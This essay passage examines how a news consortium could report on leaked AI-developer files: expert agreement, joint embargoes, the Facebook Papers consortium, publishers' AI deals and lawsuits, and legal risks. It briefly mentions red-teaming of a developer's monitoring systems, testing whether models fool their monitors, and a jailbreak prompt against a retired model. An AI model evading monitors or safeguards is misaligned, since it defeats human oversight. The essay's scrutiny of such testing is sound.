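### How far experts agree

Specialists can help with these problems, but a consortium that consults two of them may get conflicting answers. The research-judgement test mentioned earlier gives some idea of how often. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Baig and colleagues found that, before any discussion, researchers working separately preferred the same proposal from a pair 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

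The researchers then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion reached 68 per cent for strongly confident judgements but only 49 per cent for all judgements, so discussion did not help in general. The final test kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Even for these clearer cases, Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the label only 77 per cent of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

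These figures may understate how well experts can do. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Experts also had to guess which research would prove valuable. They would probably agree more often on whether a company had tested the right version of a model, but perhaps not on whether the model's remaining risk was acceptable.

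A consortium should therefore be wary of a story that depends on one expert's opinion. If three experts each had an independent 77 per cent chance of matching the label, a majority would match it about 87 per cent of the time. The gain would be smaller if all three had trained in the same place and shared assumptions. It would be sensible to have them write down their views separately before they talk, as in TASTE, and to report any disagreement that remains.

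### What technical partners can and cannot repair

A good technical partner would fix many of reporters' weaknesses in judging safety evidence. It could explain an unfamiliar test, notice a suspicious setting, recalculate a margin of error and stop a newsroom from exaggerating a real flaw. It could also help reporters ask better questions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list several that would suit an interview with any developer, such as what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to make its models fool their monitors.

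But even experts need access. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He could do this because Anthropic gave him access. A consortium's partner would usually have only the leaked files and the public model. If the files omit the failed runs, even an excellent specialist may not realise they are missing.

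A consortium may also struggle to find a partner with no stake in the result. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on one for funding or access to models. A critic of the company may be just as committed to a conclusion. The Pegasus partners dealt with this by having a second laboratory check the first one's work and by publishing the methods. A consortium could do the same, but each extra reviewer of an AI company's files might recognise the source, especially if the two once worked on the same team.

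When specialists cannot agree, reporters can still publish findings that don't depend on specialist judgment. Reporters could show that a company tested one version of a model and released another, or that it raised its risk threshold after seeing the test score, and leave open whether the released model is dangerous.

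## Joint publication and the independence of the newsrooms

When the reporting is finished, the partners have to agree on how to publish it. MANS advises them to settle the central narrative, the national stories, the date, the embargo rules, how to approach the subject for comment, and the credits. Each newsroom controls what it prints, so a partner can soften or drop a story, but it can't publish early.

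### Why everyone publishes at once

A company that dislikes a story can threaten to sue, ask a court to stop publication or complain to the newsroom's owner. This may work if only one newsroom has the story, but the company gains little by silencing one newsroom when fifty have it in several countries. "You become an easy target when you're a lone wolf," said ICIJ's Marina Walker, according to Suarez. Joint publication protects the story better than it protects the reporters, some of whom faced threats and lawsuits after the Panama Papers.

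A simultaneous release is also hard for the public to miss. The Panama Papers made front pages around the world, and the partners had published 4,700 stories by the end of 2016, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gauging the Global Impacts of the 'Panama Papers' Three Years Later*.

Walker also warned that the risk goes up with every reporter who joins. But a story is harder to suppress when more newsrooms have it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 50 per cent chance of talking any one newsroom out of a story. If ten newsrooms decide independently, its chance of stopping all ten is about 1 in 1,000. However, if each newsroom also has a 1 per cent chance of publishing early, the embargo would fail about 10 per cent of the time with ten newsrooms and 78 per cent of the time with 150. The Pandora Papers had 150 partner outlets and stayed secret for over two years, so ICIJ's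 partners are probably far more reliable than this example assumes.

The company learns of the investigation when the newsrooms offer it a right of reply. With a month to answer, as ICIJ allowed for the Pandora Papers, an AI developer could fix a dangerous flaw, which would be good for everyone, or publish its own version of events first. It could also use details in the questions to look for the source. A consortium should therefore send one agreed set of questions, because ten separate letters would reveal more.

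Some consortia also publish a database. According to ICIJ, its Offshore Leaks Database covers more than 810,000 offshore entities, and researchers at Dartmouth College used it in 2025 to study how billionaires in 65 countries hide their wealth. A consortium on AI could publish a list of the tests each developer said it ran, giving the dates and model versions and noting any missing results. Outsiders could then check the pattern of testing without seeing the leaked files.

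### A slow method and fast-changing models

AI companies replace their models much faster than consortia complete investigations. ICIJ's 2025 cryptocurrency investigation took ten months, and the Panama Papers took a year. About three months passed between the March 2026 leak of Anthropic's Claude Mythos drafts and the public release of a model of the same class.

The delay matters most for measurement claims. If reporters show that a company misreported a model's test score, the company can answer that it has already withdrawn the model. A finding about conduct stays relevant longer, because the company may use the same managers and procedures for the next release. If a developer ignored its own safety framework in March, the public would still want to know the following year. A false statement about a model can also remain a legal problem after the company withdraws the model.

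A consortium should not wait a year for joint publication if people are in danger now. The partners could agree at the start to send any urgent finding to the developer or a regulator at once, and to publish it early if nobody acts. They could hold the slower story, about how the company let the danger arise, until the joint date.

### How the Facebook Papers group came apart

The Facebook Papers consortium of October 2021 formed much faster, and it shows what can go wrong when newsrooms join up in a hurry. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had first given the company's internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories from them on 13 September. On 7 October a public relations firm working with her invited the Journal to a video call with reporters from rival outlets. Haugen offered the reporters redacted copies of the documents under an embargo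 that the group would set. The Journal's team left before the call ended, according to a column by Ben Smith of the New York Times, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Inside the big Facebook leak*.

Axios' *Too big to cover alone* (2021) reported that the firm sent out the documents on 10 October. Seventeen American news organisations took part, with a parallel group in Europe. The Columbian's *Just what are the Facebook Papers, anyway*, an Associated Press explainer, reported that they chose to publish at 7 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 25 October, partly to give Facebook time to respond. Members could attend joint briefings, but each did its own reporting. ICIJ, by contrast, requires its partners to share what they find.

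Facebook itself revealed the project a week before the publication date, when an official company account said on Twitter that more than 30 journalists were finishing a coordinated series and called it an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign". Reporters pointed out that Facebook also embargoes its own news, according to CJR, a journalism magazine.

The embargo broke on Friday 22 October, and accounts of why differ. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that the Journal, which was outside the group, published a story on Facebook's role in the 6 January riot at the US Capitol, so the group lifted its embargo on the documents behind that story. Smith described more of a quarrel, in which a New York Times reporter told the group that the paper was about to publish a story on the riot, using documents it had obtained before the consortium existed. The Times said the rules allowed this. NBC News then published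 its own story, and its reporter apologised to the others on Slack. Smith worked for the Times, but he quoted the other side's anger at length. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same evening.

The rest of the group published on Monday, when more than 50 stories appeared, according to CNN (2021). New members joined that day, and on Tuesday someone deleted the Slack workspace. The public relations firm kept sending documents until Thursday, when it paused to redo the redactions of junior employees' names, The Fine Print's *The End of the Facebook Papers Consortium* reported.

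The group had left out many newsrooms. The Information asked to join and was told that the group was not taking new members. The Guardian was admitted only after the first stories had appeared. The group had no outlets from India, South America or the Middle East, although Haugen had said she was acting because she thought the global South was in danger. A reporter at The Caravan, an Indian magazine, wrote to Haugen on 8 October and tried several more times without getting the documents. Gizmodo, a technology site that had joined late, decided on its own to share material with a few newsrooms in those regions. Haugen's firm said a second, international group would follow.

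Critics disagreed about the main problem. Alex Kantrowitz, who had joined the consortium with his newsletter Big Technology, argued in Nieman Lab's *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it* (2021) that the public deserved to read the documents, with careful redactions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the coverage was "optimized for engagement over understanding" and complained of long articles that relied on a slide title and two quotations from an unreleased 40-slide deck. CJR's *On the Facebook Papers media strategy* (2021) added that the newsrooms had duplicated each other's work, which ICIJ tries to prevent.

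Michael Hudson of ICIJ also defended the arrangement, telling Axios that although such a group could not do truly deep, global reporting, it was valuable to have many outlets make their own news judgements. Smith had expected to find that working together had led to groupthink, but he found little evidence of it. The coverage was also certainly prominent, regardless of what happened to the embargo.

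Haugen had more control than ICIJ would usually accept from a source, because her advisers decided who got the documents and when. ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, told Smith that "you can't afford to have the source dictate the story". If an AI insider released files through a public relations firm or a campaign group, the company could more easily dismiss the reporting as a campaign.

A consortium investigating an AI developer could easily end up like the Facebook group. ICIJ's partners are mostly in different countries, so a newspaper in Norway loses little if one in Peru publishes an hour earlier. But many of the reporters who know the AI companies best work for competing American outlets, and some may already have part of the same leak. The partners would need to declare what they already hold and agree in writing whether the embargo covers it. They should also decide in advance what happens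 if an outsider publishes first. It seems sensible to lift the embargo only on documents already in the news, as Axios said the Facebook group did.

### Details that could help someone cause harm

Some of the Facebook documents described how the company detected propaganda, and publishing them in full could have shown criminals and spies how to avoid detection. Gizmodo therefore appointed a small group of outside monitors, including a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union and several academics who study security or privacy, to guide its release of the files. According to Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021), it planned to start with the files that needed the fewest redactions and to have local experts review documents about other countries. Gizmodo also vetted the foreign newsrooms that asked for access.

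Some material in an AI leak, such as a model's answers about weapons, could be even more dangerous, but reporters usually don't need to print it. They can report that a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 40 tests without publishing its answers. An independent specialist can check the transcripts and confirm the count.

Deciding when to publish is harder if the finding would help an attacker. If a newspaper reports that a particular model will help with a biological weapon, it tells people which model to use. A consortium could warn the developer first and publish after a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It could also tell a regulator. Haugen gave her documents to US financial regulators and a Senate subcommittee before most newsrooms saw them. ICIJ's policy of not giving files to governments would complicate this, but the source could approach the regulator,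 or reporters could describe the flaw without handing over documents. A regulator may keep the matter secret, so the partners should set their publication date before they contact one.

A developer consulted before publication has a strong motive to call embarrassing material dangerous, and reporters may not know enough to argue. But ignoring every warning would be reckless, because the company knows its own systems best and is sometimes right. The partners can ask it to identify the exact words it wants removed and explain how someone could misuse them. California already sets a standard close to this for redactions in safety documents. An email in which a manager overrules a safety team should rarely need to stay secret. A specialist with no ties to the company can advise on difficult cases, but the newsrooms should make the decision.

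Delay can also make some details safer to publish. A prompt that got past a retired model's safeguards may be harmless a year later if newer models resist it, but instructions for producing a toxin remain dangerous because they will still work.

### Publishers that do business with AI companies

The newsrooms in a consortium may have reasons to please or attack an AI developer. Many large publishers now sell their articles to AI companies, which use them to train models or to answer users' questions. The table shows some of the main deals, which are listed in Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) and *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker by the public relations news site Everything-PR. Most of the sums come from press reports, and the companies have confirmed few of them.

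| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Wall Street Journal, The Times of London) | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer (Politico, Bild) | OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
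| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year |
| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year |
| Le Monde | OpenAI | March 2024 | Not public |
| The Guardian | OpenAI | February 2025 | Not public |
| Washington Post | OpenAI | April 2025 | Not public |
| CNN | Meta | December 2025 | Not public |
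| Groupe Figaro | OpenAI | November 2026 | Not public |

Google also runs a paid pilot scheme with more than 400 publications. The Associated Press has deals with OpenAI and Google. In November 2026, it reportedly signed Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher, to supply election results.

A deal can give an AI company influence through more than a yearly payment. Some newer contracts pay according to how often an AI product uses a publisher's articles, so a change to the product could cut the publisher's income. Others bring the developer's software into the newsroom. OpenAI announced on 16 November that its agreement with the media division of the luxury group LVMH, which owns Les Echos and Le Parisien, provides ChatGPT Enterprise to teams across the division. A reporter there who joined an investigation of OpenAI would have to avoid the ChatGPT tools their employer provides.

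Other publishers are suing. Their main complaint is that AI companies copied articles without permission or payment.

| Publisher | Company sued | Filed | Sum sought or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2023 | Reportedly billions of dollars |
| Dow Jones and the New York Post (both News Corp) | Perplexity, an AI search company | October 2024 | Survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025 |
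| Ziff Davis | OpenAI | April 2025 | No public sum |
| CNN | Perplexity | May 2026 | Over 17,000 items allegedly copied |
| More than 30 US local publishers | OpenAI and Microsoft | June 2026 | About 400 titles involved |
| Seattle Times and Newsday | OpenAI and Microsoft | September 2026 | No public sum |
| USA Today Co. | OpenAI | October 2026 | $250 million; paused until other cases are decided |
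| Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press | Anthropic | October 2026 | No public sum |

The New York Times case may decide much of this. OpenAI argues that training on articles is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The judge had not yet ruled on that when Rijo (2026) described the dispute on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI had just accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday", and the US government had sided with OpenAI on fair use.

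Some publishers both sell content to AI developers and sue them. The New York Times sells to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, and USA Today Co. has a deal with Meta. A lawsuit can also end in a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and signed an agreement with it in May 2026.

Some of the newsrooms that reported on Haugen's documents now have a conflict of interest in covering Meta. Meta pays the Wall Street Journal's owner and has deals with CNN and USA Today. *Condé Nast Strikes AI Licensing Deal with Meta* (White, 2026) reports that Condé Nast, which owns Wired, joined them in late November 2026. These outlets could still investigate Meta, but their owners might now lose Meta as a customer over a critical story.

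### Who pays for consortia

ICIJ does not depend on licensing income. About half of its $8.8 million in revenue for 2025 came from foundations, a fifth from governments, 22 per cent from large individual gifts and 4 per cent from small donors. Roughly a third of the foundation money was restricted, meaning the funder limited how or when ICIJ could spend it.

ICIJ's own *Our supporters* says the organization has a policy of keeping fundraising separate from editorial decisions and that donors have no advance knowledge of its stories. Ryle has acknowledged that funders can shape what a newsroom covers. In an interview for the Adessium Foundation's *ICIJ*, he recalled that when Adessium began giving ICIJ unrestricted money in 2009, most other funders tied theirs to something specific.

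US government money could be awkward in an investigation of AI developers, because the government buys AI from several of them and has backed OpenAI in court. ICIJ's funders in 2025 included the US State Department, and OCCRP's *Supporters* listed the State Department and the US Agency for International Development in late 2024. OCCRP's list also includes Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity.

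Grants specifically for AI reporting would raise a different problem. A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe may want stories about danger, and one set up with technology money may prefer stories about benefits. Either can influence coverage by choosing which projects to fund, without telling reporters what to write. Donors' money can also reach sources. Haugen told Smith that she accepted help with travel and similar costs from groups backed by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and otherwise paid her own way. A consortium should ask its sources about such support and disclose it to readers.

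### Whether these ties affect the reporting

The trackers record payments and lawsuits but don't measure coverage, so they can't show whether an editor softened a story because of a contract or exaggerated one because of a lawsuit. At least one paid publisher has reported critically on its customer. The Financial Times signed with OpenAI in April 2024, and a year later published insiders' claims that the company had rushed its safety tests.

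That example shows only that a deal does not always prevent a damaging story. The greater worry is that a deal could keep other stories from running. Researchers could check whether publishers' coverage of a developer changed after they signed a deal, and compare this with any change at publishers that had no deal. This comparison would still miss story ideas that reporters never proposed, so internal emails or testimony from the journalists would be better evidence.

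A newsroom that is suing a developer faces the opposite temptation. The Intercept, which obtained the military's AI contracts, has also sued OpenAI over copyright. The contracts are genuine regardless of who published them, but OpenAI could fairly ask why The Intercept emphasised some pages over others.

A consortium would include many of these publishers. Of the roughly 75 partners that ICIJ named for 2025, at least nine have licensing deals with AI companies, directly or through their owners: CNN, Der Spiegel, El País, The Guardian, The Indian Express, Le Monde, The New York Times, The Times of London and The Washington Post. The number is probably higher, since the trackers do not list every publisher in Google's scheme. These nine include some of the partners with the largest audiences. Many of the others are public broadcasters or small non-profit newsrooms.

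Having some partners with AI deals and others suing AI developers makes it harder for one partner's conflict of interest to stop a finding from being published. If every partner can see the files, an editor who drops a story to protect a contract knows that others may run it. But opposing conflicts do not cancel out, because a publisher with a deal might omit a damaging fact while one with a lawsuit overstates it, leaving readers with two misleading stories.

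A larger group also gives the company more to complain about, because the company can list every partner that is suing it and call the investigation a bargaining tactic. Publishers have made that easier by negotiating together. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 organisations, including The New York Times and The Economist, recently joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Facebook had much weaker grounds when it called the 2021 reporting a campaign.

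The partners could reduce the problem by giving the central jobs, such as editing the shared findings and handling the company's replies, to newsrooms that neither sell to the developer nor sue it. They could also publish a list of every partner's deals, lawsuits and relevant grants alongside the stories. Reporters at a publisher suing the developer would have to stay away from any confidential material its lawyers obtained through the lawsuit. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, for example, a judge in January 2026 upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

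## What legal risks newsrooms face

An AI developer that objects to a story based on leaked files can ask a court to block it, sue for defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets, or demand the source's name. American law makes it very hard to block a true story, but it gives reporters less protection when a court orders them to name a source. These protections differ in other countries, and a consortium's partners work under many legal systems.

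### Publishing leaked files in the United States

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. The ruling did not protect the newspapers from punishment after publication. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify a ban.

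The leading case on publishing unlawfully obtained material is Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001). Someone had secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off people's front porches, and radio stations broadcast the tape. The officials sued under wiretapping laws and lost, although the stations had reason to know the recording was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the facts that the stations had played no part in the recording, that they had obtained the tape lawfully, and that the call was about a matter of public concern.

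A memo showing that a developer had skipped safety tests would very probably be a matter of public concern too. The harder question is what the reporter did to get it. According to *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained*, by Clary, Griffin and colleagues, courts since Bartnicki have mostly asked whether the reporter became involved before or after the source broke the law. In 2019 a federal judge in New York held that WikiLeaks could publish emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, because journalists may ask for documents that someone has already stolen. The judge did not decide whether they may ask a source to steal documents. In 2021 an appeals court protected a non-profit that had allegedly paid $5,000 for documents three days after the theft. But in 2000 another appeals court held that a television station could be liable because its reporter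 had advised a source on how to make illegal recordings.

Legal risk affects how reporters can check whether a leak is complete. If an AI company's employee has already copied a folder of test results, a reporter can ask for the rest of the folder and for anything else the employee already has. Asking the employee to go back into the company's systems for missing runs is riskier. Some courts, as Clary and colleagues point out, have treated persuading a source to share confidential information as ordinary reporting, so that request might still be lawful.

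People who have promised to keep something secret have less legal protection than reporters. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that Congressman James McDermott had no right to give the press an illegally taped call, because he had a duty of confidentiality as a member of the House ethics committee. A consortium's technical partner who once worked for the developer or tested its models under a confidentiality agreement could have a similar problem.

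Confidentiality agreements can also frighten newsrooms that never signed them. In 1995 CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, because its lawyers feared that his old employer would sue the network for encouraging him to break his contract. CBS broadcast the full interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published his sworn testimony. A newsroom's lawyers could have the same worry about interviewing an AI safety researcher who has signed a similar agreement.

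A court has also blocked a story because it contained dangerous technical information. In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, ordered the magazine The Progressive not to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article without access to classified files. The government argued that it was still secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen works it out. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful, so the case is a weak precedent.

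Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models with questions about nuclear weapons. A leaked file of the answers could revive the issue, because it might contain information that the Atomic Energy Act restricts. The government would have a much weaker case against a story that reported only how often a model gave dangerous answers.

### If the story is wrong

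If a story wrongly accuses a developer of hiding a failed test, the developer can sue for defamation. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials suing for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures, which would almost certainly include a leading AI developer in a dispute about its safety record. An honest misreading of a test log would rarely meet that standard, but ignoring a specialist's clear warning might.

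English law is harder on publishers. A company must show that a statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but the publisher must then prove that the statement is true or rely on another defence. The most useful defence for a consortium protects a publisher that reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The judge would look at how the reporters worked, so records of who checked the logs, which experts disagreed and how long the developer had to respond could decide the case.

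### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an American company sue in federal court over information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. People who disclose a trade secret can be liable if they had reason to know that it came from someone with a duty to keep it secret. The company can ask for damages and an injunction, which is a court order to stop. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

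The act has no exception for journalists, so they have to rely on the First Amendment. In Ford v. Lane (1999), the carmaker tried to stop Robert Lane from posting internal documents that Ford employees had leaked to him on his website about the company. One document described quality problems with a Mustang engine. The judge thought Lane had probably broken Michigan's trade secrets law, but refused to stop him from publishing because Ford's commercial interest could not justify a prior restraint.

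In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, Andrew Bunner had posted DeCSS, a program that could unlock encrypted DVDs. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that an injunction against him would not violate the First Amendment if the code was a trade secret that he had improperly disclosed. It considered the code a purely technical matter of little public concern, and noted that he had not posted it to comment on any public issue. The film industry still lost the injunction, because a lower court found in 2004 that DeCSS had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer a secret.

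Model weights are much closer to Bunner's code than to Lane's documents. A rival that downloads a developer's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and readers learn nothing about safety from billions of numbers. A memo on skipped tests, by contrast, would be little use to a rival, and readers need to see its wording. Trade secret law protects a competitive advantage and was not designed to hide embarrassing conduct, though a developer might argue that the memo is valuable because customers would leave if they read it.

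In the WikiLeaks case, the Democratic Party also argued that some of the stolen documents were trade secrets. The judge answered that if this label were enough to make WikiLeaks liable, it would make any newspaper liable too. But the Supreme Court has not settled the point. In Bartnicki, it declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects the disclosure of trade secrets of purely private concern.

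Much of what an AI insider might leak would fall between the memo and the weights:

| Leaked material | Use to a rival | Reason to publish it | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on skipped tests | Little | The wording is evidence | A demand for the source's name |
| Test scores and logs | Some, if they show how the tests work | Readers need the scores, but seldom the full logs | A claim that the methods are trade secrets |
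| Designs for safeguards | Considerable | Reporters can describe a weakness without the design | An injunction, especially if publication would help attackers |
| Source code | High | A few lines may prove a point | An injunction, as in Bunner, and a copyright claim |
| Model weights | Very high | None for a news story | An injunction, large damages and possibly a criminal investigation |

The partners could also break the law before they publish anything. American export controls restrict sending some weapons-related technical information abroad, and uploading it to a server that foreign colleagues can read may count as sending it. Lawyers should therefore review hazardous files before the consortium shares them. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and most reporting isn't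 done with that intent.

### When a court demands the source's name

A company that fails to stop a story may care more about finding out who leaked it. Most American states have shield laws, which let reporters refuse to name a source, and New York's is among the strongest. In 2013 the state's highest court refused to make Jana Winter, a Fox News reporter based there, testify in Colorado about who had told her of a notebook kept by the gunman in a cinema shooting.

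California's law matters most for AI because several of the largest developers are based there. In O'Grady v. Superior Court, Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased audio device to two websites. An appeals court ruled against Apple in 2006, holding that the shield law covered people who publish news online and that the Stored Communications Act barred the websites' email provider from handing over messages in a civil case. The court also found that Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means, since it had questioned employees but not under oath. AI developers can now search their own records much more thoroughly, so a court might more readily accept that a company had tried everything else.

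California's shield law protects reporters from being held in contempt of court for refusing to identify a source. If the newsroom is itself the defendant, a judge may still be able to penalise it for refusing, for instance by deciding a disputed fact against it. A developer can also try to avoid state law by suing a suspected leaker under the federal trade secrets act, because the federal court would normally apply federal rules on whether a reporter must testify.

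The United States has no federal shield law to protect reporters from having to identify their sources. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, a panel that investigates possible crimes. The House of Representatives passed a shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not. But many federal courts give reporters some protection in civil cases. In Washington, D.C., a litigant seeking a source's name must show that the name is central to the case and that the litigant has exhausted other reasonable ways of getting it.

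That test did not protect Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter. In 2022 the scientist Yanping Chen, who was suing the FBI, subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had told her about the FBI's investigation of Chen. Herridge refused to say, and a judge fined her $800 a day for contempt. *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge suspended the fines while Herridge asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and reimbursed the $14,400 she had already paid. Stern, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, noted that Chen might win as little as $1,000. The Court could decide as early as December whether to take the case.

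An AI developer could use the same tactic by suing a former employee for leaking and calling the reporter as a witness, without accusing the newsroom of anything.

### Searches and subpoenas in 2026

The federal government has also become more willing to pursue reporters. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted rules that largely prevented prosecutors from seizing reporters' records or forcing them to testify about their work. Its *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) withdrew those limits on 2 May 2025. Prosecutors still generally need the Attorney General's approval, and they should have made all reasonable attempts to find the information elsewhere and have grounds to think it is essential to the case. They can delay telling the reporter if notice would seriously threaten the investigation or national security, or put lives at risk.

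The policy binds only the department, so it wouldn't limit a subpoena from an AI company. It has also been a weak restraint within the government. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. They took a phone, two laptops, an audio recorder, a hard drive and a watch. Magistrate Judge William Porter later criticised the government for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, which severely limits such searches, when it applied for the warrant. He refused to return the devices but ruled that the court would search them itself, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). Tampa Free Press' *Federal Court Blocks FBI From Reviewing Seized Materials Of Washington Post Reporter* reported that a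 second judge, Anthony Trenga, upheld that ruling.

During the search, agents put Natanson's finger on the sensor of a Post laptop and gained access to its data, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Was the FBI Raid on a Washington Post Reporter's Home* (2026). Partners in any consortium with a shared database should therefore unlock their devices with passwords instead of fingerprints, and log out of the database whenever they stop work.

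Prosecutors subpoenaed reporters at The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal but had withdrawn the subpoenas by late June, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). In July, prosecutors tried to make three New York Times reporters testify about their sources for stories on the president's new aircraft. They also sought the phone records of two reporters' spouses and one reporter's mother. The government withdrew the subpoenas for testimony after Judge Arun Subramanian told its lawyers that subpoenas should be "the last step", according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026).

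In another case, still open in late November, prosecutors have subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter, to make him name his sources for a New York Times story about a failed Navy operation in North Korea. They have also secretly obtained his phone records, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources*. The subpoena covers two years of reporting and about two dozen confidential sources, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026). A magistrate judge recommended in July that Cole be required to comply, and the district judge scheduled a hearing for 19 November.

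Reporters had more success on 10 November, when a federal appeals court told a lower court to narrow an order for LinkedIn to hand over a group of journalists' records. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in the 18 months the order covered, so it would have exposed many sources with no connection to the leak. The appeals court refused to cancel the order, however, according to Buchanan (2026), in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

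These investigations concerned government secrets, whereas most information inside an AI company isn't classified. But a leak about a developer's military work could bring in prosecutors as well as company lawyers. Even a narrow order to an online service could reveal which employee had messaged a reporter.

### England and the European Union

In England, a company suing for breach of confidence normally has to show that the information was confidential and that someone received it under a duty to keep it private, then used it without permission. The duty can extend to a newspaper that knows its source broke a confidence. The newspaper can argue in its defence that the public interest in publishing outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

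Appleby, the offshore law firm at the centre of the Paradise Papers, sued the BBC and the Guardian under this law in December 2017. They were the only ones it sued of the more than 90 media organisations that had worked on the project. Appleby wanted damages, its documents back and an order against further use of them. The parties settled in May 2018 without a trial, so no judge ruled on whether publication had been lawful. The newsrooms admitted no liability but told Appleby which of its documents they might have used.

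A similar settlement could endanger a source in an AI case. Appleby said hackers had taken its files, but an AI company would probably be looking for an insider, and a list of the documents used would help it find that person.

European human rights law gives reporters some protection against orders to reveal their sources. In Goodwin v. United Kingdom (1996), a British company had obtained an injunction against a magazine story based on its confidential business plan, and an order requiring the trainee reporter, William Goodwin, to reveal his source. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the disclosure order violated his freedom of expression. It reasoned that the injunction had already prevented most of the harm, and that the company's wish to find a disloyal employee was not enough to justify exposing the source.

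Unlike American law, the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive explicitly requires courts to reject a claim if the defendant obtained or disclosed the secret in exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including media freedom. Another exception covers revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. A story about skipped safety tests could qualify for both exceptions, but publishing a developer's full code would be much harder to defend. National courts apply the exceptions, and a newsroom that qualifies may still have to pay lawyers for months before a judge rules in its favor.

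### Lawsuits meant to wear critics down

A company can use a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, to burden a newsroom with legal costs and delay, even if it expects to lose. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss such a case early. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, and the company must then show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If the company can't, it normally pays the defendant's legal fees. However, the procedure doesn't apply to claims under federal law, so a developer could avoid it by suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

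The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024. Campaigners called it "Daphne's law" after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. The directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant provide security for costs, and penalise abuse. It also lets them refuse to enforce judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the EU, which would help a European newsroom sued in the United States by an American developer.

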